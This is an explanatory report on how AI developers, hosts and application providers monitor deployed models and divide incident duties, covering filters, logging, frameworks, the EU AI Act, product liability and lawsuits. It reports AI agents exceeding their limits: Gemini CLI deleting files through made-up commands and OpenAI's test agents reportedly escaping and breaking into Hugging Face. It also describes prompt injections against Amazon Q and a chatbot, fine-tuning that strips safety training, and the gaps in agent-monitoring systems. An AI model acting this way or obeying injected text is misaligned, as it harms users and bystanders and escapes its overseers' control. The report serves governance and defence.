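# How Developers and Application Providers Monitor Deployed AI Models and Respond to Incidents

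## Companies and software layers behind an AI application

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can write, translate, answer questions and produce computer code without separate training for each task. Companies test these models before release, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that real use brings failures these tests cannot anticipate, for example when people attack the model or use it in ways nobody planned. Post-deployment monitoring means noticing these failures, and incident response means limiting the harm and recovering from it.

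A model usually reaches the public through several companies. One trains it, another may run it, and a third builds the product. When something goes wrong, each holds part of the evidence and controls part of the remedy.

### The companies

A firm that sells a homework tutor for secondary-school pupils might build it on another company's model. The firm pays to use the model and adds an interface, a set of instructions and a few tools. This firm is the application provider. The company that trained the model and releases new versions of it is the developer. The host is the company whose servers run the model for customers, which may be the developer or a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The end users are the pupils and any school that buys the tutor for its classes.

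One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for instance, trains models, sells access to them and runs its own application, ChatGPT. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to identify relationships among about 9,700 organisations, and warns that responsibility fragments when many organisations produce a system jointly. The tutor may also depend on more than four parties. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds chipmakers, suppliers of training data, and intermediaries that sell services such as monitoring or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular use). It also notes that companies often disclose little about whom they depend on.

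### One request through the layers

If a pupil types "Do question 4 for me," the tutor's software puts the application prompt in front of that message and sends both to the model. The application prompt is a standing set of instructions that the application provider has written and the pupil normally does not see. It might give the subject and the age group, and require hints instead of full answers. The software usually sends earlier messages from the same conversation as well.

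An input filter, a separate program or model that can block text, then screens the message. The application provider and the host may each run a filter with different rules, so a message can pass the provider's filter and be blocked by the host's. The pupil sees the same refusal whichever filter blocks the message.

The text that gets through goes to the model, which generates a reply. Safety training takes effect at this point, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. The results of that training are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An application provider that uses a hosted model cannot change these weights, so it can only write a better prompt, add a filter or choose another model.

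For question 4, the model may produce a tool call before an answer. A tool call is structured text that names a tool, such as a calculator or a textbook search, and gives its inputs. The tutor's software usually runs the tool and sends the result back to the model in a second call, although some hosts run certain tools themselves. One question from a pupil can therefore produce several calls. The possible effects of an error also depend on which tools the model can use. A tutor that can only search a textbook can do little beyond giving a bad answer, but one with access to the school's records could change a mark.

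An output filter checks the reply before it reaches the pupil. Many products display text while the model is still generating it, so their filters must either check incomplete text or briefly delay it.

The application provider and the host can log different information about the same event. The application provider can record the pupil's account, the conversation and what each tool did. The host can record the customer's account, the text of each call, the model version and its own filters' decisions. Matching the two sets of records is difficult unless the companies have agreed on a shared identifier for each request.

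### What each company can see, change and switch off

The tutor firm can call the model directly through the developer or through a cloud host. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the weights, the firm can also download the weights and run the model itself. The table shows what is technically possible under each arrangement, though contracts and privacy settings often allow less.

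| Route to the model | Company | Can see | Can change | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the developer | Developer, acting as host | Text of each call, including the application prompt and tool results; replies; the customer's account | The model and its safety training; its own filters; usage limits | One customer's access; a version of the model |
| Direct from the developer | Application provider | End users' accounts; whole conversations; tool actions | Application prompt; tools; its own filters; which available model it calls | A tool; an end user's account; the whole product |
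| Through a cloud host | Developer | What the host or the application provider passes on | Later releases of the model | Supply of the model to the host, within the contract |
| Through a cloud host | Host | Text of each call and reply; the customer's account | Its own filters; usage limits; which versions it offers | One customer's access; the model for all its customers |
| Through a cloud host | Application provider | Same as on the direct route | Same as on the direct route | Same as on the direct route |
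| Downloaded weights | Developer | Nothing from copies that others run | Later releases only | Its own downloads, but no existing copy |
| Downloaded weights | Application provider, acting as host | Everything from the end user's account to the model's internal workings | Everything, including the weights and the safety training in them | Its own copy and product |

When the tutoring application connects directly to the developer, the developer may hold the text of every call and still not know that the user is twelve years old. The tutoring firm may know the pupil's age and school year but cannot tell whether the same trick is working on other applications. Sidhu and colleagues conclude more generally that no single actor sees every sign of harm, because the signs are spread across cloud providers, downstream developers and applications.

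A company that holds the data may not be examining it. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms attributed to AI systems, several updates had made ChatGPT behave more like a friend and confidant. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company missed the scale of the problem even though it was the developer, host and application provider.

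Roles change most when the tutor firm downloads the model's weights. The firm gains full control of the model and takes on all the work of hosting it, including filtering and logging. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. If the firm runs the weights on rented servers, the server company can cut off access to them, though it may be unable to see the conversations.

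### Three kinds of misconduct

Misconduct is harmful or forbidden conduct by an end user, an application or the model itself. The source matters because the remedies differ. A company can suspend the user, redesign the application or retrain the model, but only one of these may address the cause.

*AI-Driven Cheating Scandal Uncovered at Brown University* (2026) describes a case of misconduct by end users, in which at least 50 students used ChatGPT to cheat on a take-home economics exam. It is an entry in a monitor of AI-related harms reported in the news, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The students' conduct was wrong because of the exam's rules, but asking for help with an economics problem is ordinary, and the text of a question need not reveal that the person asking is taking an exam.

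An application's design can also be at fault. FoloToy, a toymaker, sold a talking teddy bear named Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Researchers at the Public Interest Research Group, a US consumer organisation, found that the bear explained how to light matches and talked about sexual fetishes. The OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025) records that FoloToy suspended sales and began a safety review. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* that OpenAI suspended the toymaker's access to its models. An explanation of how to light a match is harmless to most adults, but FoloToy put a general-purpose model inside a toy for small children. One could also blame the model, since GPT-4o produced the words.

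The model itself was at fault in a case involving Gemini CLI, a Google tool that lets a model work on a user's files by issuing typed commands. According to the OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), the tool issued hallucinated (made-up) commands, and users permanently lost files. No user had asked for the deletion. But the same entry also lists poor checking of commands, a weakness of the application, among the tool's faults.

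Most real cases are mixed in this way. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sorts cases by misuse, failure and security, and treats these categories as aids to analysis that can overlap. The security category covers outside attackers who exploit a system and who may be neither its end users nor its makers.

### Incidents, near misses and flaws

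An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A flaw is a reproducible weakness in a model or application, whether or not it has harmed anyone.

Suppose the homework tutor answers a chemistry question by advising a pupil to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, which releases a toxic gas. If the tutor gives the same advice when asked the same question again, it has a flaw. The event is a near miss if a teacher stops the pupil from mixing them, and an incident if the pupil breathes the gas.

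The OECD's *Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant Vulnerability Exposes Cloud Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw that let Amazon's coding assistant run configuration files from a code repository without asking the user. An attacker who planted a malicious file in the repository could run commands on the user's machine and steal the user's cloud credentials. The AI Incident Database classifies a vulnerability that nobody has yet exploited as an "issue", not an incident.

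The OECD's monitor classes the Kumma case as an incident on the ground that it directly harmed children, but the case is less clear than this label suggests. The press coverage behind the AI Incident Database's *Alleged Harmful Outputs and Data Exposure in Children's AI Products* includes a report on what the bear said to safety testers. Such tests show that the product has a flaw, but an incident in the strict sense requires that a child was harmed.

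Usage of the term "incident" varies because it has no standard definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents, and found no consensus on the term as of July 2025. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues still found that some definitions require actual harm while others include potential harm. Statutes add narrower categories for the events that companies must report.

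An incident at Amazon in July 2025 falls on the line between the two. A hacker added a prompt to the official Amazon Q extension for VS Code, a widely used code editor, that directed the assistant to wipe users' files and disrupt their cloud resources. Fortune (2025) reported that the altered version passed Amazon's checks and stayed public for two days. It did no known damage. TechSpot's *Amazon's AI coding assistant exposed nearly 1 million users* reports that Amazon's security team concluded a technical error would have kept the code from working as intended, while the hacker claimed to have disabled it on purpose.

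The AI Incident Database accepts near harm as well as harm, and its editors entered the event as Incident 1158, *Alleged Malicious Wiping Command Found in Amazon Q AI Assistant*. According to Atherton and McGregor, an event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, and a built-in safeguard that worked as designed does not normally qualify. A mistake in the attacker's own code plausibly meets this condition.

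Under the OECD's written definitions, the Amazon event is instead an AI hazard. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event that directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

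The OECD's own monitor nevertheless labels it an incident. Language models assign the monitor's labels from news articles and summaries. The explanation attached to the OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) says that no damage occurred but that the risk was enough to justify the label. The label on the OECD's *WPP Executives Targeted by Deepfake Scam Using AI Voice Cloning* (2024) has the same defect, because its explanation refers to "direct harm" even though the attempt to defraud the advertising company failed. A count of the monitor's incidents will therefore include some hazards, and totals from the two databases cannot be compared without checking the individual cases.

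### Sharing, reporting and responding

Like "incident", the word "reporting" has no settled meaning. It can refer to a pupil's complaint, a message from the tutor firm to the developer, or a formal notice to a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed stricter usage in May 2026. Its brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separates three activities that people often treat as one.

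Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and it doesn't need a particular event to trigger it. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response is the work of containing an incident, reducing its effects and recovering from it, often under time pressure and before anyone fully understands the cause.

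In the tutor example, a developer shares information when it warns other developers about a phrasing that gets past its filters. It reports an incident when it notifies a government office after a serious injury. The tutor firm responds to an incident when it turns off chemistry questions the same evening.

The Forum gives practical reasons for keeping these separate. Companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. Early reports will be unreliable if companies must name the root cause before they have found it. A company required to report incidents may still lack the staff and procedures to respond to them. The Forum would leave the sharing of many near misses voluntary because it fears that broad reporting requirements would make serious cases hard to spot.

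That last recommendation deserves some caution because the Forum's members are among the companies that mandatory reporting would bind, and narrow triggers would leave them with less to report. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, whereas AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The Forum has so far piloted its own sharing arrangement only among its six members, so a near miss at the tutor firm would be included only if a member learned of it and passed it on. The Forum also describes incident response as led mainly by the affected developer. This suits the large-scale risks the Forum addresses, but for the tutor, the application provider may be the one to take the first useful step, since it can switch off a tool or feature without waiting for anyone else.

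## Dividing duties between developer and application provider

The tutor firm can switch off chemistry questions the same evening, but that ability does not by itself oblige it to do so. A contract, a statute or a court ruling after someone is hurt can create a duty to act, and these may place that duty on different companies.

### Tests for assigning a duty

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators should divide responsibility according to each company's contribution to a risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. The paper covers regulated businesses such as banks and online platforms, but the same criteria suit most applications built on another company's model.

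Contribution rules out the fewest companies. If the tutor tells a pupil to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, the developer contributed by training a model that gives such advice, and the tutoring company contributed by offering it to teenagers. Under the knowledge criterion, the responsible company is the one that understood the danger. Under the control criterion, it is the one that could have changed the outcome. For prevention, lawyers often use the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's argument that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

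Knowledge and control often lie with different companies. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use the models. The firms that adapt a model know more about its use, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. Some failures also occur because several companies' choices interact badly, even though each choice was reasonable on its own.

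Judging a company on what it knew can give it a reason to monitor less. A company that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance, as Reed and colleagues point out, whereas thorough monitoring produces evidence that it knew. Regulators could weaken this incentive by judging a company on what it could have found out at reasonable cost.

The tests give conflicting results for Kumma, the FoloToy teddy bear that discussed sexual fetishes using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both companies contributed to the risk. FoloToy knew that small children would be listening, while OpenAI knew more about how GPT-4o behaves under pressure and was the only one that could notice the same problem in other toymakers' products. OpenAI had slightly more control, because it could cut off every bear from its models, whereas FoloToy's suspension of sales didn't affect bears already in people's homes.

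FoloToy could have prevented the problem most easily, either by spending a few days asking the bear awkward questions before the first sale or by blocking sexual topics altogether. OpenAI would have had to restrict GPT-4o for adults as well, or inspect its customers' products. But if fifty toymakers had the same fault, it might take less work for OpenAI to run a single check whenever a customer registered a children's product than for all fifty to test their own toys.

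The tests help assign individual tasks, though they don't show that any single company was responsible for the whole episode. FoloToy should have tested the toy, and OpenAI was better placed to warn other toymakers.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's split

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project under the standards body OASIS, and its founding members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It has published two divisions of responsibility. The earlier one is a single paragraph in its *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025). "Providers" (model developers, agent developers and hosts) are responsible for the model's robustness, its safety training, the servers and a standard set of guardrails. "Consumers" (application developers and the organisations that use their products) are responsible for prompts, application-level filters, compliance monitoring and incident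 detection.

Making consumers alone responsible for detection is hard to defend, because each sees only its own product. The framework also has a sample chart of incident roles, but everyone on it works for the same organisation. Its "incident commander" has the authority to take the model offline. If the commander works for the tutor firm and the model runs on a developer's servers, the commander can only stop the firm's product from calling it.

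CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), approved in May, is much more detailed. It divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Its main rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. The accountable party answers for the result, while a responsible party does the work, and the two can be different companies.

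CoSAI illustrates the split with an example in which a prompt injection, an attack that uses text to override a model's instructions, gets past a customer-service chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for keeping customers' systems separate, which limits the damage. The application developer is responsible for checking inputs and for the controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access and having an incident plan. Dividing responsibility this way is more useful than blaming one company, because each company learns which of its own controls failed.

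The division of duties also depends on how a customer obtains the model. A customer that builds its own application on a managed platform is responsible for the application's prompt, but if it buys a finished application, the seller is.

CoSAI does not always follow its own rule. For highly autonomous agents, it gives the application developer and the company that supplies the agent platform "shared accountability". It is also unclear about who is accountable for filters. One table lists the model provider as accountable for content filtering and the application developer as only supporting it, while another lists the application developer as accountable for the application's safety systems. If a toy's filter misses sexual content, both entries seem to apply.

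The largest gap is in incident response. CoSAI warns that triage stalls when nobody is responsible for detection, containment and repair, but none of its tables assign those tasks across companies. An appendix instead includes a sample prompt for asking a language model who is responsible for each step. The framework does assign a few related duties. Platform providers should notify customers of incidents on their platforms, and model providers should disclose vulnerabilities. The framework leaves liability and remedies to law and contracts.

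Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) uses a simpler definition, which makes an application provider accountable for controls within its own infrastructure and the products it offers. This definition identifies who maintains the tutor's filter but, like the earlier one, leaves unclear who must act when a harmful reply depends on both the filter and the model.

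### A division of incident duties

The following table is an original proposal, not a summary of any law or published framework. It applies the four tests to six tasks in an incident involving a hosted model. A developer that also hosts the model takes on both the developer's and the host's duties.

| Task | Who leads | What the others owe | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Application provider for harm to its end users; host for patterns across customers | Developer passes on signs of a weakness that could affect other applications | Knowledge |
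| Deciding how serious it is | Application provider if one product is affected; developer if the fault could appear in several | Each supplies records that the other lacks | Knowledge |
| Switching off | Application provider first; host if the application provider does not act in time | Host warns the customer before cutting it off, unless waiting would add to the harm | Control |
| Notifying | Application provider tells end users; developer tells its customers; each tells authorities where the law requires it | Host forwards warnings to customers whom the developer cannot identify | Knowledge |
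| Fixing | Developer for the model; application provider for its prompt, tools and filters; host for its own filters | The others keep temporary blocks in place until the fix works | Control and cost |
| Retesting | The company that made the fix, then the application provider on the finished product | Developer and host announce changes that could undo the fix | Control |

The application provider is the first to shut something off because it can usually disable the smallest part. The tutor firm can turn off chemistry and keep history running, whereas the host might have to cut off the whole product. But the host still needs the right to step in, since the application provider may be unreachable or may itself be responsible for the misconduct.

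The developer and the application provider should each be free to switch off their own part without the other's consent. Restarting should involve both companies, because one may not know what the other has found. They should agree in advance what evidence would be enough to restore access if the developer blocks the application provider over a dangerous fault.

The tutor firm and the host both lead detection because they look for different things. The tutor firm receives a pupil's complaint, while the host sees a burst of similar prompts from forty customers. Having two leads seems to break CoSAI's rule of one accountable party, but making either company accountable for both kinds of detection would give it a duty it could not carry out.

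The proposal is weakest for small firms. A tutoring company with four employees can't monitor its product overnight, so it may depend on the host to notice trouble and apply a temporary block. The host might reasonably charge for that service, or refuse to serve risky products whose makers can't respond.

Notification needs to be a firm duty because companies disclose little when they have a choice. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings. This evidence is limited because the filings are written for investors, and a company may have warned its customers in some other way.

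When a model's weights are open, the application provider takes on the host's duties in the table, and the developer has to publish its warnings because it has no complete list of users.

### The accountability horizon and the reply from contracts

Companies can carry out any such division only if they know enough about one another. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh doubt that they do, and use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see along its supply chain. The tutor firm may know its host and the developer but not the contractor that labelled the training data. The developer may know the tutor firm but not the school that has connected the tutor to its records. A company cannot check what others beyond its horizon are doing or tell which of them to warn.

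The way engineers divide their work adds to the problem. David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Software engineers build in modules, which lets one team use another's work without knowing how it works internally. Many interviewees did not see the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as theirs to answer or within their power to address. Someone building a general component could leave responsibility for its uses to the customer, who could in turn leave responsibility for its faults to the maker. Interviews with 27 people cannot show how common this attitude is or how often it leads to harm, but they show how a duty can go unmet without anyone deciding to avoid it.

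Companies can assign these duties by contract. A tutoring company and a developer could agree on a phone number that someone answers at night, a shared identifier for each request, a period for keeping logs and a deadline for passing on warnings. CoSAI recommends adding responsibility tables to supplier contracts and testing the arrangements in joint exercises. In *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Irish law firm Matheson similarly advises makers of medical products to establish who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides on remedial action. Matheson says their contracts should then secure the information they need to investigate a safety problem.

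Reed and colleagues accept that companies could in theory contract for such information, but they expect this to fall short because suppliers will keep some of it confidential. The buyer also has to know what to request, and the supplier has to understand why the buyer needs it. For example, a tutoring company can easily demand 24 hours' notice of a new model version, but would find it hard to demand a description of a failure that neither it nor the supplier has thought of.

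Contracts therefore work best for tasks the parties can name in advance, including most of the six in the table. They bind only the companies that sign them, so a warning may still have to pass from company to company under separate contracts before it reaches the school. The terms a company gets also depend on its bargaining power. A large bank may be able to negotiate an emergency contact, but the tutor firm will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

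### What developers' standard terms provide

Developers revise their terms often, so a customer has to check the version that binds it. In the versions in force in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all required business customers to follow a usage policy and held them responsible for how people used their products. Their rules on children's products differed. Google's terms for the Gemini API, which gives customers direct access to its models, barred them from building services directed at people under 18 or likely to attract them, which would rule out the tutor. Anthropic allowed organisations to serve minors if they added safeguards such as age checks, content filtering and monitoring.

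Developers' terms differed in how quickly they allowed a customer to be suspended. Google Cloud's general terms gave a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of the usage policy after Google requested it, although Google could suspend the customer immediately to protect its service or other customers. Anthropic could suspend access once it reasonably believed that a customer or one of the customer's users was breaking its policy, and promised reasonable efforts to give written notice. Under such a clause, one pupil's misconduct could in principle cause every class to lose access to the tutor before the firm had heard about it.

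All three companies offered paying customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them and cover their legal costs and damages, against claims that the service infringed copyright or other intellectual property. These indemnities did not cover claims that a bad answer had injured a child. Customers also had to indemnify the companies. OpenAI's terms made customers cover third-party claims arising from the applications they built, while Anthropic's focused on customers' inputs and forbidden uses. If an injured pupil's family sued OpenAI over a tutor built on its model, OpenAI could therefore try to recover its legal costs and any damages from the company that built the tutor.

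These clauses establish which party may cut off the other and who pays for certain lawsuits. They do much less to guarantee that a developer will warn its customers about a newly found flaw in the model's behaviour. Contracts can assign incident duties, but under standard terms a small customer's duties will probably be clearer than the developer's.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. In the Act, "provider" can mean either the company that develops a model or the company that develops a system built on one. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system, such as a school.

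Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to integrate the model into their own systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy and the technical means of integrating it. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is classed as posing systemic risk, a category for the most capable models.

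This duty extends the accountability horizon somewhat, but only in one direction and only in general terms. Reed and colleagues note that developers do not have to tailor the documentation to a particular use and probably couldn't. The tutor firm may learn from the documentation that a model sometimes gives unsafe advice about chemicals, but it must still find out for itself how the model answers a thirteen-year-old doing homework.

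Article 25 deals with companies that change a system's role. It belongs to the Act's rules on high-risk systems, a category that includes certain uses in education, employment and other sensitive areas. Once those rules apply, a company will become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow, if it does any of these things:

- puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system, unless a contract allocates the duties otherwise;
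- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose a school company buys the homework tutor and turns it into a system that marks exams and determines pupils' grades. Evaluating learning outcomes is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the school company would become the provider. The tutor firm would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to cooperate and supply necessary information and technical access. It would not have this duty if it had clearly specified that nobody may turn the tutor into a high-risk system.

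The same article also requires the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies it with components or services to sign a contract setting out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This partly answers the objection about bargaining power, since a supplier could not refuse to discuss the matter. The parties still have to work out what the help consists of.

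The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, as an indicative test of when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The test is met if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for other models.

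Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand homework questions falls far below this threshold, so the tutor firm would remain the provider of its application but would not become the provider of a model. A company that crossed the threshold would have duties only for its modification, such as documenting the new training data, unless the model posed systemic risk. The heavier duties for such models would then apply.

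The amount of compute used to modify a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. A modifier who did this would contribute heavily to the risk, know about it and control it, but would not come close to meeting the Commission's compute criterion for becoming the model's provider.

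### Liability for defective AI products in the EU

After harm has happened, the dispute turns to compensation. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four kinds of redress: recourse halts a harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it and prevention stops it from occurring. Liability law mainly provides reparation, though the prospect of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Incident duties mainly serve recourse, repair and prevention.

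In the second half of 2025, the European Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have created separate liability rules for AI (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). This left most claims to national law. The main common EU rules are now in the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

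Liability under the Directive is strict, meaning that an injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Directive treats software as a product even when customers use it over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that damage includes medically recognised psychological harm, which is relevant to chatbots because they may harm people without physically injuring them. Only natural persons can claim, so a school could not use the Directive to recover its own losses.

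Liability can extend up the supply chain. Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* lists component makers among those an injured person can sue, along with the maker of the finished product and anyone who substantially modifies it outside the original maker's control. A general-purpose model inside an AI tutor seems to be a component. If a pupil inhaled gas after following the tutor's advice, the family could sue the tutor's provider. On this reading, they could also sue the model's developer if a defect in the model had made the tutor defective. The two companies could still use their contract to settle which of them ultimately pays, but a disclaimer between them would not defeat the family's claim.

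Updates keep a manufacturer exposed to liability after release. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect arose after it released the product. Legal 500 reports that this defence is unavailable for defects caused by software updates, or by a lack of necessary safety updates, where these are within the manufacturer's control. Matheson adds that a product remains under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, itself or through someone else. A developer that replaces a hosted model every few months will therefore struggle to use this defence for a fault in the latest version. A developer of open weights has a stronger defence once others have changed its model. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product can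 be liable for it.

Records will affect who wins product liability claims. Courts will be able to order defendants to disclose evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant fails to comply, the court will presume that the product was defective. The presumption also applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage, as Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* sets out. These rules make poor record-keeping less attractive, but they don't remove the incentive Reed and colleagues describe, because a company can't disclose evidence it never collected.

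EU member states have been slow to put the directive into national law. In June 2026, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* counted ten member states with published drafts and only one, Hungary, with an adopted law. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, although Matheson reports that the responsible department expected to meet it. A private person generally cannot enforce a directive against a company until the country has put it into national law. The 1985 rules still govern older products, but Jones Day notes that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules. It is still uncertain how courts will apply this to a hosted model that changes continually. In the UK, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products too, but its consultation runs until January 2027.

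### What courts have decided so far

Courts have been quickest to hold responsible the company closest to the harmed person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline had to pay a customer $812.02 after the chatbot misstated its bereavement policy. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US federal court allowed a claim against a company further up the supply chain, a vendor of hiring software alleged to have acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide whether the vendor was liable.

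*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to testing the liability of a developer behind an application. Megan Garcia sued in a federal court in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot service that Character Technologies ran on its own model. She also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed to the technology behind the model and supplied computing services.

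In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the application as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google for making a component of the application and for allegedly aiding the wrongdoing. At this stage she was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided how far a supplier of AI technology is liable for someone else's application. Google was also allegedly much more involved than a developer that only sells access to its model.

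California's case against OpenAI concerns the company's own testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices and letting its agents enter other companies' systems without permission. He also alleges that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a whole community.

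The state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. As of 17 November 2026, no court had ruled on either claim.

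No application provider took part in the Hugging Face attack, so even a win for California would not settle how a developer and its customers should share their duties. A win could still affect how much monitoring courts expect of developers. The nuisance claim is notable because Hugging Face was a bystander to the test, and the claim does not depend on a contract or a sale.

In other suits against OpenAI, at least eight US states allege that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice, the Associated Press reports. British Columbia has sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). A ruling for the province could mean that companies must tell the authorities when they find signs of planned violence in their own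 records. OpenAI was the developer, host and application provider in that case. If the homework tutor received a similar message, a court would still have to decide whether the tutor firm, the host or both should have reported it.

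## Detecting misconduct after release

Companies look for misconduct in steps. They run fast, cheap checks on every exchange, and slower, more expensive checks on the few that seem to need them.

### From filter to investigator

The first check is a real-time filter on inputs or outputs. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells application providers about a free moderation tool and suggests a custom filter as an alternative. A custom filter can be much stricter than the host's because it has to suit only one product.

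A filter that must decide almost instantly will make mistakes, so many companies add a slower check. Sidhu and colleagues describe systems that pass flagged exchanges to classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that use more computing power and take more time. OpenAI sometimes holds back a reply while it runs extra checks, then either releases the text or stops the request. A safety notice alone does not mean that OpenAI has found a violation.

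Slower review can also cover the model's own misconduct. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that examines the reasoning and actions of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The system looks for signs that an agent has misread its instructions while handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. It can stop the conversation and alert the application provider. But the review runs alongside the work, so an agent with access to a school's records might change a mark before the alert arrives. For some types of connection between the application and the model, the system sends alerts but can't stop the agent, and it doesn't cover Chat Completions, a widely used interface.

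Developers then look for patterns across an account. For GPT-5, OpenAI sorts requests by risk and emails a warning to customers whose requests repeatedly reach the high-risk level. If the high-risk requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the customer loses access to the model.

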